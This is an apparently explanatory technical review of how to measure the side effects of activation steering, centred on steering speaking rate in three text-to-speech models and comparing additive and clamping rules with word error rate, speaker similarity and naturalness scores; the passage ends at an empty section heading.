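# Using tasks with separable style and content to test how specific steering methods are

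## What steering is, and how its side effects can be measured apart from its purpose

Activation steering changes what a neural network produces by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without retraining its weights. Researchers have used it on language models to reduce flattery, control refusals and bring out character traits. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (Verdini, Asonitis et al., 2026) uses it to make synthetic voices talk faster or slower. A few hundred examples are often enough to set up steering, and an operator can turn it up, down or off with a single number.

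*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering rarely changes only the intended behaviour, and that researchers usually look for side effects afterwards, using a few hand-picked measures. In the cases people worry about most, such as refusing dangerous requests, the intended change can be hard to tell from the unwanted one, because in both the model complies more often. The two are easier to separate in speech, where one measurement gives the speed of the voice and another shows whether it still says the right words.

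### Activations, layers and steering vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, then passes the vector through a stack of processing blocks, or layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a range of 12 to 96 or more blocks in *Transformers*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. Each block computes a result from the token's current vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the numbers in it after a given block are the activations at that layer. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, and starts again with that token added to the text. The kind of speech model that Verdini and colleagues steered works the same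 way, except that its output tokens stand for snippets of sound.

A widely held hypothesis says that high-level properties of a text, such as politeness or caution, correspond to directions in the space of activations. If so, one can find the direction and push along it. The commonest recipe for finding it is the difference of means. It starts from contrast pairs, examples that differ in the property one wants to change and agree in the rest. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, give the model a choice between taking a quiz now for one dollar and taking it in a week for two. One copy of the text ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient answer, and everything before that letter is the same. The researcher runs the model on both copies of every pair, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages the two groups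 separately, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average over the examples that have the property and μ₋ the average over those that lack it. The result v is the steering vector. While the model generates new text, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The model continues from h′ instead of h. The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the property and a negative one pushes away from it. Additive steering adds the same αv at every step, whereas clamping sets the activation's coordinate along v to a chosen value.

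Adding such a vector predates the averaging. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) took the difference from a single pair of prompts, sometimes just two words such as "love" and "hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs, which reduces the noise from any single pair.

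Averaging removes only accidental differences, though, and any difference that runs through all the pairs remains. For example, an invented model might have two coordinates, the first for speed and the second for loudness, and the people who recorded the fast examples might also have spoken a little louder. If the fast examples average (3, 2) and the slow ones (1, 1), then v is (2, 1). Adding v to an activation of (2, 1) gives (4, 2), which makes the voice both faster and louder. The unwanted change in loudness is visible in this vector because we know what each coordinate represents, but Llama 2 7B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has 4,096 unlabeled coordinates at each layer.

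The strength of steering, α, matters as much as its direction. Hundia and colleagues tried five values of α, from 1 to 10, at each of 22 layers, which makes 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model. If α is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the output becomes incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains this with a simplified model in which a concept is a set of tokens. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, so over some range of α the concept's tokens become more likely while the others become less likely. Beyond that range, the probability concentrates on a handful of tokens. The peaks also shift with context, so no single α is best for every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real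 concepts are more than sets of words, but their predictions held up in tests on eleven language models. The pattern also fits the tendency of over-steered models to repeat themselves.

### Efficacy, specificity and side effects

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, judge steering on two counts. Efficacy is how much the intervention changes the target attribute, the property it is meant to change. Specificity is the extent to which it changes only that. Everything the steering should leave alone is an off-target attribute, and any change in one of those is a side effect. The word "collateral damage" fits when the change does harm. (The louder voice in the toy example is a side effect, and some listeners might prefer it.)

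Measuring a side effect takes a subtraction. Choose a measure m of the off-target attribute, apply it to the steered model and to the same model without steering, and take the difference:

side effect = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

The second term is easy to forget. Models also make mistakes without steering, so a steered model that gets 5% of its words wrong may have got 5% wrong before steering.

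Most of the literature has measured efficacy, which is easy to achieve on its own because a large enough α will nearly always change something. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight had checked for general damage, using the coherence of the text or scores on standard tests. Only two had checked behaviour closely related to the target, one of them only in part. Goyal and Daumé split specificity into general, control and robust kinds, and they found no earlier checks of the robust kind. They also point out that a method can score well on AxBench, a large steering benchmark, while wrecking the reply, because the task requires models to work a concept into their answers even where it makes no sense.

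### When one score covers both

Most evaluations of steered text rely on a judge, a second language model that grades the output. Hundia and colleagues give an example of how this goes wrong. They steered Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from the people in charge. The test question asked whether the model would mind being changed to talk in the style of a particular book. At a steering strength of 2, it replied in fluent, cheerful prose that it was ready, and the judge gave it +5 on a scale from −5 to 5. At a strength of 10, the reply opened in the same eager tone but then got stuck asking over and over what would make it "even better", and the judge gave it +3.

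Judged on corrigibility alone, the second reply would count as a success, though a somewhat weaker one than the first. Hundia and colleagues also asked the judge to grade fluency from 0 to 2, and the looping reply got 0. They warn of a similar error with hallucination, the invention of facts, where a judge can mistake nonsense for the behaviour it was told to look for. They therefore discard any combination of layer and strength unless more than 28 of its 32 replies score at least 1 for fluency. This removes the settings that often produce incoherent text, but a setting can still pass if every reply is in noticeably clumsy English.

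Another way to keep broken output from counting as steered output is to give it a separate label. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the judge labels each reply as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. It agreed with a human annotator 94% of the time. But because each reply gets only one label, a reply that is on target and half broken must be labeled as one or the other, and the labels don't record how damaged it is.

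*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) has the judge give three marks from 0 to 2, one of them for fluency, and combines them with a harmonic mean, an average that low marks reduce sharply. A zero on any mark makes the whole score zero, so the looping reply would get nothing, which is an improvement. But the combined score doesn't show why a reply scored in the middle. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 whichever mark was the 1, so a method that steers weakly can get the same score as one that slightly garbles the text.

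*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) separately scored whether the wanted concept appeared, whether the text was fluent, and whether it followed the instruction. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, two of the models it tested, steering that successfully inserted the concept significantly lowered both other scores.

The loss of fluency is clearly damage, but the loss in following instructions is harder to interpret. One of the test prompts asks for a myth, and the concept to insert is "carrot". A story full of carrots is what the steering was meant to produce, but it is also a somewhat odd answer to someone who only asked for a myth. Part of the apparent side effect may therefore be the intended effect, counted again as a failure to follow instructions. A better judge will not help much, because the task itself makes the two effects overlap.

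### Two methods with the same effect

For spoken words there is an old and well-understood measure. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, define the word error rate (WER) by lining up a transcript with the reference text and counting the fewest changes that turn one into the other:

WER = 100 × (substituted + dropped + inserted words) / (words in the reference text)

Verdini and colleagues had their steered voices read a fixed sentence of 17 words, so one wrong word gives a WER of 5.9% and two give 11.8%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but don't lengthen the reference. A voice that reads the sentence perfectly and then adds 20 more words has a WER of 118%. All words count equally, so missing "Tuesday" raises the WER no more than missing "of". The transcript normally comes from speech recognition software, which makes some of the errors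 itself.

In an invented example, a researcher has a speech synthesizer read a 17-word sentence in 20 different voices, 340 words in all, and wants the speech to be a quarter slower. The researcher tries two steering methods and tunes the strength of each until the speech reaches the requested speed.

| Invented figures | Words per second | Word errors (of 340) | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.40 | 17 | 5.0% |
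| Method A | 2.55 | 20 | 5.9% |
| Method B | 2.55 | 136 | 40.0% |

The two methods have the same efficacy, since both produce the same slow-down, but their side effects on the words are 0.9 percentage points for A and 35 for B. Because this is a matched-effect comparison, stronger steering can't explain B's larger side effect.

A judge who rates only how slow the voice sounds would score A and B equally. Averaging slow-down and accuracy separates them but still misleads. If each method's score is the mean of the percentage of the requested slow-down it achieved and 100 minus its WER, A gets 97 and B gets 80. But a third method that achieves only 65% of the slow-down, with a WER of 5%, also gets 80. That method slows the voice too little but makes few errors, whereas B makes four errors for every ten words, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell them apart.

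### What makes a task separable

The speech example works because the task is separable, meaning that the target and off-target attributes can vary independently and each has its own measure.

It must be possible to express any content in any style. Any sentence can be read slowly or quickly, for example, and reading it slowly is no less correct. The carrot myth fails this condition because its target is itself a piece of content. Agreeing with a user who has the facts wrong also fails it, because the agreement is itself the error.

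Each measure also has to be unaffected by the other attribute, which can be hard to arrange. If an evaluator computes speed by dividing the number of words in the script by the length of the recording, a voice that skips half the sentence will be scored as a fast talker. Style can also distort the content score, if the recognition software struggles with very slow speech and records mistakes the voice did not make. Long words take longer to say than short ones, so it helps to compare speeds on the same sentence, as Verdini and colleagues do. With language-model judges, the usual safeguard is an instruction. The fluency rubric in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* tells the judge to disregard the topic and the concept, and not to treat a reply as defective because the length limit cut it off mid-sentence. Whether judges follow such instructions needs to be tested, and the +3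 for the looping reply gives some reason to doubt that they do.

If the slow and fast examples in the contrast pairs contain different words, the difference of means will pick up some of that variation in wording, and the steering vector will add it to every sentence it steers. Holding the content fixed prevents this. Verdini and colleagues took recordings of people reading aloud and used standard audio software to make a slower and a faster copy of each, keeping the words, voice and pitch the same.

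That software is the last ingredient, a known transformation that changes the style and leaves the content alone. Most tasks lack one. Besides making contrast pairs, it can serve as a reference. In the invented example, the researcher could stretch the 20 unsteered recordings to 2.55 words per second. If the stretched recordings also had a WER of 5.9%, the extra 0.9 points under method A would be no more than slow speech adds anyway, and A would have done no damage to the words that this measure can detect. Without the reference, the researcher can't tell how much of the 0.9 points comes from the steering and how much from the recogniser's difficulty with slow speech. Verdini and colleagues say that pitch, timbre and emotion have no such clean transformation, and that it remains open how far their recipe extends beyond speed.

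### Earlier work with separate scores: RAVEL and SAEBench

The practice of scoring wanted and unwanted changes separately came into this field partly from interpretability, the study of how networks represent what they know. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test from things that each have several attributes, such as some 3,500 cities with their country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. A method being tested must find the part of the activations that holds one attribute.

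To check the answer, the researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city", copy that part of the activations, and paste it into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". If the model now continues with "Asia", that part holds the continent. They then paste the same part into a run on "People in Paris speak", which the model should still complete with "French". The cause score is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute changes as it should, and the isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. This method swaps values between two runs, whereas steering adds a vector, but the two scores correspond closely to efficacy and specificity.

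Huang and colleagues then average the two scores, and this average has the usual weakness of giving credit to an intervention that does nothing. Because they used only prompts that the model answers correctly, such an intervention would get a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 100, for an average of about 50. In their tests on Llama 2 7B with cities and other items that the methods had not seen in training, swapping the entire activation averaged 40.5, a sparse autoencoder 48.6 and the best method 60.1. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations up into many components, of which only a few are active at a time.) The first two methods therefore scored lower than leaving the model alone would. The separate scores, which Huang and colleagues also report, are more informative because they show that taking in a larger part of the activations generally raised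 the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

They also found that some attributes could not be separated. Under all five supervised methods they tried, changing the country also changed the language, and latitude and longitude changed together. Language and continent could be separated. Because the five methods have different training objectives but failed on the same pairs, the model itself most likely stores those attributes together. A specificity score therefore reflects the model as well as the method, and a poor score does not necessarily mean that a better vector exists.

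*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the RAVEL test as one of eight measures for comparing more than 200 sparse autoencoders, and it also averages the two scores. Its example is an intervention that makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. Country and language are the pair that even the best method in RAVEL failed to separate in Llama 2 7B.

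## Speaking rate and words in synthetic speech

Speaking rate and wording can vary independently, unlike a city's country and language in the RAVEL tests. Verdini and colleagues used this independence to measure the side effects of steering in three open text-to-speech systems, Qwen3-TTS, MOSS-TTS and CosyVoice2. Each system reads a text aloud in the voice of a person heard in a short recording. Speaking rate is the target attribute. The words, voice identity and naturalness of the sound are off-target attributes, and each has its own measure.

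The idea of changing speed from inside a speech model slightly predates the term "activation steering". *Speaking Rate Control of end-to-end TTS Models by Direct Manipulation* showed that editing the vectors produced by the text encoder of Tacotron2, an earlier system, can control its pace. Verdini and colleagues also examine side effects closely and compare two rules for applying the same steering vector.

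### A direction for speed

Their time-stretched contrast set starts from 500 recordings of 39 people, each 2 to 12 seconds long. The fast copies run at 1.4 to 2 times the original speed and the slow copies at 0.55 to 0.8 times. The software uses WSOLA, which cuts the sound into short overlapping slices and moves them closer together or further apart to change the speed without changing the pitch. They then fed the original, fast and slow versions through the speech model as if it had generated them, and recorded the activations at one block. This gave 20,000 to 32,000 activations per speed.

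Averaging them gives a slow mean μ₋, a neutral mean μ₀ and a fast mean μ₊, and from these come a direction, a centre and a coordinate:

v̂ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖  c = μ₀  s(h) = ⟨h − c, v̂⟩

The steering vector v̂ is the ordinary difference of means, shrunk or stretched to length 1. The coordinate s(h) is the distance of an activation h from the neutral centre, counted along v̂, with positive numbers on the fast side. Half the gap between the average fast coordinate and the average slow one serves as the unit, Δ:

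Δ = ½ (average of s over fast speech − average of s over slow speech)

In Qwen3-TTS, Δ is 1.85. An operator chooses the steering strength k in units of Δ, so k = 2 gives a coordinate of 2 × 1.85 = 3.7, and k = 0 means neutral speech. The centre matters because the neutral mean does not lie halfway between the other two means in any of the three systems. Some work on text models omits the centre. For example, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines clamping with a coordinate measured from zero. In the speech systems, omitting the centre would shift the meaning of every k by a different amount in each model.

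*Implicit learning and individual differences in speech recognition* explains that speeding up a recording with WSOLA shortens all the sounds of a sentence equally, while people talking fast run sounds together and sometimes drop them. The vector therefore represents tempo alone, which is an advantage when testing specificity. Steering towards natural fast speech would probably drop a few syllables, which the WER would count as errors.

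### Adding and clamping

Both rules move the activation along v̂, at every generation step, at the position of the token the model is about to produce:

additive: h ← h + kΔ v̂
clamp: h ← h + (kΔ − s(h)) v̂

Suppose k = 2, so kΔ = 3.7. The coordinate is already 3.0 at one step and has overshot to 4.5 at another.

| Coordinate before the edit | Additive: change and result | Clamp: change and result |
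|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | +3.7, giving 6.7 | +0.7, giving 3.7 |
| 4.5 | +3.7, giving 8.2 | −0.8, giving 3.7 |

The additive rule pushes by the same amount regardless of how fast the speech already is, and at 4.5 it pushes in the wrong direction. Clamping makes only a small correction when the coordinate is near the target, and moves the coordinate back if it has passed the target. Clamping twice in a row has the same effect as clamping once.

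An oversized push that might do little harm once can compound, because each token becomes part of the recording that the model continues. If the last second of speech came out too fast, the model continues from fast speech, and the additive rule pushes it further. To observe this, Verdini and colleagues had Qwen3-TTS read one very long sentence in ten voices and tracked the speed over a moving window of four words. Under additive steering at k = 2, the speech kept accelerating to the end. With the clamp at the same k, it reached its new speed within a few words and stayed there. Averaging over the whole sentence or using a short one would hide this difference.

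Clamping could flatten the rhythm of the speech because it holds the coordinate at the same value at every step. In ordinary speech, the coordinate presumably rises and falls as a speaker hurries over some words and lingers on others. The experiment does not measure rhythm directly.

### Readable at nearly every layer, changeable at a few

Steering also requires choosing a layer. A common shortcut is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether the speech is fast or slow, and then to steer at the layer where the probe does best. Verdini and colleagues compared the probes' performance with the effect of steering at each block. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random fast example above a random slow one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). To measure the effect of steering, they clamped one block at a time at k = 2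 and k = −2, in ten voices, and took the difference in words per second between the two settings.

In all three systems, the probe's AUC stayed close to 1 at almost every depth. The difference in speed was about zero in the early blocks, peaked around the middle of the network, and fell towards the output. A high AUC therefore did not predict where steering would work. Verdini and colleagues chose their layers based on the steering results: block 14 of 28 in Qwen3-TTS, 18 of 36 in MOSS-TTS and 14 of 24 in CosyVoice2.

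Other studies have found similar mismatches. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that where a standard method locates a fact in a language model does not indicate which layer to edit if you want to overwrite it. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotion in three models that handle text, sound and images together. The best layer for a probe was 29%, 81% and 100% of the way through the three networks, and the best layer for steering was at 54%, 48% and 74%. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards joy at the best layer for the probe had no more effect than steering in a random direction.

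Wang and colleagues report a gap of about 26-fold, but that figure compares editing four layers with editing one. Between single layers, the gap is about sevenfold, and the interval around the better result just includes zero. They suggest that late edits fail because the next word is already determined by then. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion abruptly becomes the top candidate at layer 23, a few layers after steering works best and before the probe peaks at layer 27. Their formula based on this idea predicted the best steering layer exactly in one model and to within one layer in another, but was off by nine layers in the third.

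A probe can also mislead after the edit. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, steered speech recognition systems to try to reduce their errors on some groups of speakers. In Wav2Vec2, they pushed recordings of men towards the direction for women. The share of these recordings that a probe at the next layer classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the word error rate (WER) got slightly worse, going from 36.76% to 36.88%.

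Probes can still help in choosing layers. Bourrel and colleagues found one case, age in a system called HuBERT, in which the probe peaked at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. Hundia and colleagues chose layers in text models using a different reading measure, d′, which divides the distance between the two group averages along the steering vector by the spread within the groups. In multiple-choice tests of five behaviours, including sycophancy, they tried steering at the three layers with the highest d′ and kept the best. This recovered a median of 97% of the improvement that a search over 22 layers could find, while using only the layer with the highest d′ recovered 83%.

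d′ probably gave the better result because it has no upper limit. AUC reaches its maximum of 1 once the two groups stop overlapping, but d′ keeps growing as they move apart, so it can still rank layers that all have an AUC of 1. Hundia and colleagues also made the choice easier by leaving out the first ten layers, where they expected steering to be weak. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, their method picked layers that lowered the score from 86% to 82%, although the best layer would have raised it to 88%. Verdini and colleagues report only AUC, so it isn't known whether d′ would have found the middle blocks for speech.

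### The slow extreme

To see how each rule fails, Verdini and colleagues set k = −2, a setting for very slow speech, and had each system read the same 17-word sentence in voices new to it, 50 for Qwen3-TTS and 20 for each of the others. They measured speed, WER, naturalness, similarity and runaway rate. Naturalness is scored by UTMOS, a program that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5. For similarity, a speaker-recognition network turns the output and the original voice sample into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, with 1 meaning the same direction. The runaway rate is the share of readings that reach the length limit without stopping.

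| System | Rule | WER (%) | Words per second | Runaway (%) | Similarity | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | Unsteered | 6.6 | 3.54 | 0 | 0.71 | 3.39 |
| | Additive | 86.1 | 0.56 | 92 | 0.10 | 1.98 |
| | Clamp | 8.6 | 2.14 | 0 | 0.52 | 2.76 |
| MOSS-TTS | Unsteered | 13.5 | 3.48 | 0 | 0.84 | 3.12 |
| | Additive | 40.6 | 0.67 | 25 | 0.53 | 2.13 |
| | Clamp | 9.1 | 2.05 | 0 | 0.79 | 2.93 |
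| CosyVoice2 | Unsteered | 7.3 | 3.44 | 0 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| | Additive | 55.3 | 2.13 | 0 | 0.73 | 2.98 |
| | Clamp | 16.2 | 2.46 | 0 | 0.81 | 3.26 |

Additive steering severely degrades the output of all three systems. Qwen3-TTS rarely stops and loses the voice it was meant to copy, MOSS-TTS becomes hard to understand and sounds like someone else, and CosyVoice2 finishes on time but garbles more than half its words. In Qwen3-TTS, the additive rule raises WER by 79.5 percentage points over unsteered speech, while the clamp raises it by 2.0.

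Verdini and colleagues describe the Qwen3-TTS voice as barely slower, even though it measures only 0.56 words per second. A recording that runs on to the length limit without finishing its sentence will have few words per second at any tempo. The measure of the target attribute is therefore affected by this failure, and without the runaway rate beside it, additive steering would seem to be the more effective method.

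WER also misses side effects on the voice itself. Clamped Qwen3-TTS gets nearly as many words right as the unsteered model, but its similarity to the speaker it copies falls from 0.71 to 0.52, and its naturalness drops by 0.63. The clamp preserves the voice much better in MOSS-TTS, where similarity falls by 0.05, and in CosyVoice2, where it doesn't fall.

Slow speech can be difficult even for a system built to produce it. In *VoXtream2*, Torgashov, Henter and Skantze (2026) trained a speech model with built-in speed control. At its slowest setting, the WER rose from 3.3% to 16.5%, while similarity to the original voice barely changed, from 0.624 to 0.620. When they listened to the failures, they found invented material, repeated words and fillers such as "uhm". They had designed the model to add fillers at slow speeds, as people do, so part of the rise in WER is intended. The other errors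 suggest that some of the errors at k = −2 may come from a shortage of very slow speech in a model's training data, which a better steering rule would not fix.

### The same speed-up from both rules

The table above compares the two rules at the same steering strength, but their effects can differ. Adding kΔ and clamping to kΔ produce the same activation only when the coordinate starts at zero. In CosyVoice2, k = −2 slowed the voice to 2.13 words per second with the additive rule and 2.46 with the clamp, so some of the additive rule's extra errors could come from the greater slow-down.

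A matched-effect comparison removes this doubt. Verdini and colleagues set two target speeds that a user might plausibly ask for, 0.75 and 1.25 times normal. For each system and rule, they looked for the k that reached the target, then tested it on 20 new sentences in 5 voices. The necessary strengths were small and quite different. For the slow target in MOSS-TTS, the additive rule needed a k of −0.66 and the clamp needed −1.47. For the fast target, the additive rule needed the larger k, 0.99 compared with 0.66 for the clamp.

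As a reference, they also time-stretched the unsteered recordings of the same sentences to the target speeds.

| System | Method | Speed, slow (target 0.75) | Speed, fast (target 1.25) | WER, slow (%) | WER, fast (%) | Naturalness, slow | Naturalness, fast | Similarity, slow | Similarity, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | Additive | 0.85 | 1.30 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.34 | 3.24 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
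| | Clamp | 0.74 | 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.23 | 3.28 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| | Time-stretch | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.85 | 3.14 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| MOSS-TTS | Additive | 0.79 | 1.32 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 3.04 | 2.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| | Clamp | 0.72 | 1.24 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 2.91 | 2.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| | Time-stretch | 0.75 | 1.25 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 2.60 | 2.96 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| CosyVoice2 | Additive | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 3.36 | 3.44 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
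| | Clamp | 0.73 | 1.23 | 1.7 | 17.6 | 3.37 | 3.40 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| | Time-stretch | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.83 | 3.19 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

At these speeds, the additive rule no longer looks especially risky. In Qwen3-TTS, the two rules have error rates within 0.1 percentage points of each other, and no recording runs away. In MOSS-TTS, the additive rule has the lower WER when slowing down and the clamp when speeding up. When speeding up, CosyVoice2 gets 17.6% of its words wrong with clamping and 4.1% with additive steering, so clamping is not safer in every case, although the results at k = −2 alone would suggest that it is.

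The matching is imperfect, which weakens some of these comparisons. Additive steering never reached the slow target in Qwen3-TTS or the fast one in CosyVoice2, so Verdini and colleagues measured its side effects at a milder change. Speeding a voice up by 16% is easier than speeding it up by 23%. Still, the time-stretched CosyVoice2 recordings are 25% faster and have a WER of 0.7%, so speed alone doesn't cause many recognition errors, and nearly all of the clamp's 17.6% WER must come from damage to the words.

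### A thousand other voices

Settings that work on 20 sentences may fail on others. Verdini and colleagues therefore tested the same values of k, without further tuning, on the English part of Seed-TTS-Eval, a public benchmark with 1,088 utterances in 666 voices. They switched to the benchmark's own tools for measuring WER and similarity, so the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Each cell below gives the WER, with the speed relative to the unsteered voice in brackets.

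| System | Unsteered | Additive, slow | Clamp, slow | Additive, fast | Clamp, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.4% | 2.4% (0.77) | 2.7% (0.68) | 1.4% (1.22) | 1.6% (1.26) |
| MOSS-TTS | 7.0% | 5.3% (0.76) | 5.0% (0.74) | 7.5% (1.33) | 7.9% (1.30) |
| CosyVoice2 | 2.4% | 3.0% (0.74) | 3.0% (0.75) | 4.2% (1.21) | 17.6% (1.29) |

The speeds were roughly right, between 0.68 and 0.77 for the slow target and between 1.21 and 1.33 for the fast one. As before, CosyVoice2 failed when clamped fast, again with a WER of 17.6%. This weakness is probably not due to chance, because it reappeared with new voices, new sentences and a different recogniser.

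The voice changes more than the words do. Speaker similarity falls most when Qwen3-TTS is clamped fast, from 0.581 to 0.471, while the WER rises by only 0.2 points. As a reference, Verdini and colleagues measured the similarity of all 442,890 pairs of voices in the benchmark. The median for two different people was 0.087, and only one pair in a thousand scored above 0.466. They conclude that each steered output stays closer to its true speaker than 999 in 1,000 pairs of strangers are to each other. The typical steered voice does resemble its true speaker far more than a stranger would, but 0.471 is an average over 1,088 recordings and is barely above 0.466, so many individual recordings must fall below that threshold.

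### Whether the measures themselves react to tempo

A drop in naturalness or similarity might come from the steering or from a measure that scores slow speech differently. The slow and fast time-stretched recordings are made from the same unsteered readings, so any difference between their scores must come from the tempo change or the stretching software.

In each of the three systems, the WER of the slow and fast stretched versions differs by at most 0.4 percentage points. The recogniser is about equally accurate at both speeds, so the errors in the matched-effect table come from the steered voices. This may not hold for every recogniser. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026), stretching sentences lowered the WER of Whisper, a widely used recogniser, from 21.4% to 16.4% on words that were deliberately hard to make out.

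Whisper is also the recogniser in Seed-TTS-Eval, where slowing MOSS-TTS down cut its WER from 7.0% to about 5%. Steering may have made that voice clearer, or Whisper may simply do better on slow speech. The other two systems did slightly worse when slowed, which is evidence against a general advantage for slow recordings. Testing time-stretched recordings on the benchmark would settle the question, but Verdini and colleagues don't report such a test.

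In every system, recordings slowed by time-stretching score about 0.3 points lower on UTMOS, a measure of naturalness, than those sped up by it, for instance 2.85 against 3.14 in Qwen3-TTS. Overlap-add software may leave more audible traces when it lengthens speech than when it shortens it. UTMOS may also penalize slowness itself, a bias it would have learned from human ratings. *Scalable Audio-LLM System for Speech MOS Evaluation* (2026) reports that human raters gave slow samples slightly lower scores in a collection of 20,000 synthetic recordings. Under either explanation, part of the naturalness lost at k = −2 may be unrelated to steering. The clamp scores higher than the time-stretch on UTMOS in five of six comparisons, which is evidence in its favor, but the stretching software is an imperfect reference.

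The most likely confounder for similarity is the length of the recording. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) examined several speaker-recognition networks, including ECAPA-TDNN, which was used to compute the similarity scores at k = −2. The networks' vectors contain almost no information about speaking rate, but they reflect duration enough to partly distinguish a person's short recordings from the same person's long ones. A 17-word sentence lasts 4.8 seconds at the normal speed of Qwen3-TTS and 7.9 seconds under the clamp, so some loss of similarity could come from length alone.

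Slower speech alone can't explain much of the drop in voice similarity in Qwen3-TTS, so most of the drift in its voice is real. The clamp slowed MOSS-TTS by almost exactly the same factor on the same sentence, but similarity fell by only 0.05, compared with 0.19 in Qwen3-TTS. The slow and fast versions of the stretched recordings also differ in similarity by no more than 0.04.

Carbonneau and colleagues found that speaker-recognition vectors mostly capture pitch and timbre and miss habits of rhythm, such as how long a person holds vowels or pauses. If clamping flattens a speaker's rhythm, the similarity score would barely change. They propose a separate measure that compares how long different kinds of sound last, which would suit this experiment well.

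People would notice some of what these programs miss. Verdini and colleagues ran a small listening test in which 36 listeners made 800 comparisons between clamped Qwen3-TTS and a time-stretched version of the unsteered voice, hearing the same sentence at the same speed. They preferred the clamped version in 48.2% of cases and the stretched one in 40.8%, and heard no difference in the rest. The overall preference is statistically significant (p = 0.027), but it is not significant in the slow or fast half alone. So at moderate speeds, steering sounds at least as good as time-stretching, the standard tool. The test included no unsteered recordings at normal speed for comparison, and it covered only Qwen3-TTS, not the system that garbles its words.

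### Speed control in CosyVoice3 without a WER

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to control the same attribute. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on CosyVoice3, a later version of CosyVoice2. Their autoencoders have 16,384 components, or features, about 50 of which are active at a time. Gemini, a language model, then labelled each feature using the text passages or one-second clips in which the feature was most active. Feature 3024, at layer 20, is about variation in speech rate.

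To steer with feature 3024, Koriagin and colleagues convert an activation into feature values, shift that feature's value by a chosen multiple of its usual size, convert everything back, and replace the original activation with the result. They tried this on 10 texts in each of 40 voices. The voiced (non-silent) part of a recording normally lasted 3.96 seconds. It grew to 10.57 seconds at a strength of −50 and shrank to 2.75 seconds at +50.

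These are large effects from a single feature, and Koriagin and colleagues state that the spoken content is preserved. However, they don't report WER or speaker similarity for the steered speech in the main text or the appendix. The claim may well be true, but their evidence is about duration, which can't show that the words are unchanged. A recording can become 2.7 times longer because every word takes longer, or because the voice repeats itself, adds fillers or fails to stop. It can become shorter because words are missing. Additive steering in Qwen3-TTS and the slowest setting of VoXtream2 both produced errors of this kind, and the slow-down in CosyVoice3 is larger than any that the clamp achieved. The rule is also additive, since it shifts the feature by a fixed amount whatever its current value.

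The method could also have a side effect unrelated to speed, because the autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly. At layer 20 it captures about 82% of their variance, the lowest figure of any layer. The rebuilt activation replaces the original, so the remaining variance is lost even if feature 3024 is left unchanged. Anyone measuring specificity here would want to compare three recordings: one from the untouched model, one passed through the autoencoder with a steering strength of zero, and one that is steered. Measuring the WER of each at the two speeds that Verdini and colleagues used would show whether this method does better or worse than a clamp.

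### Attributes without a time-stretch

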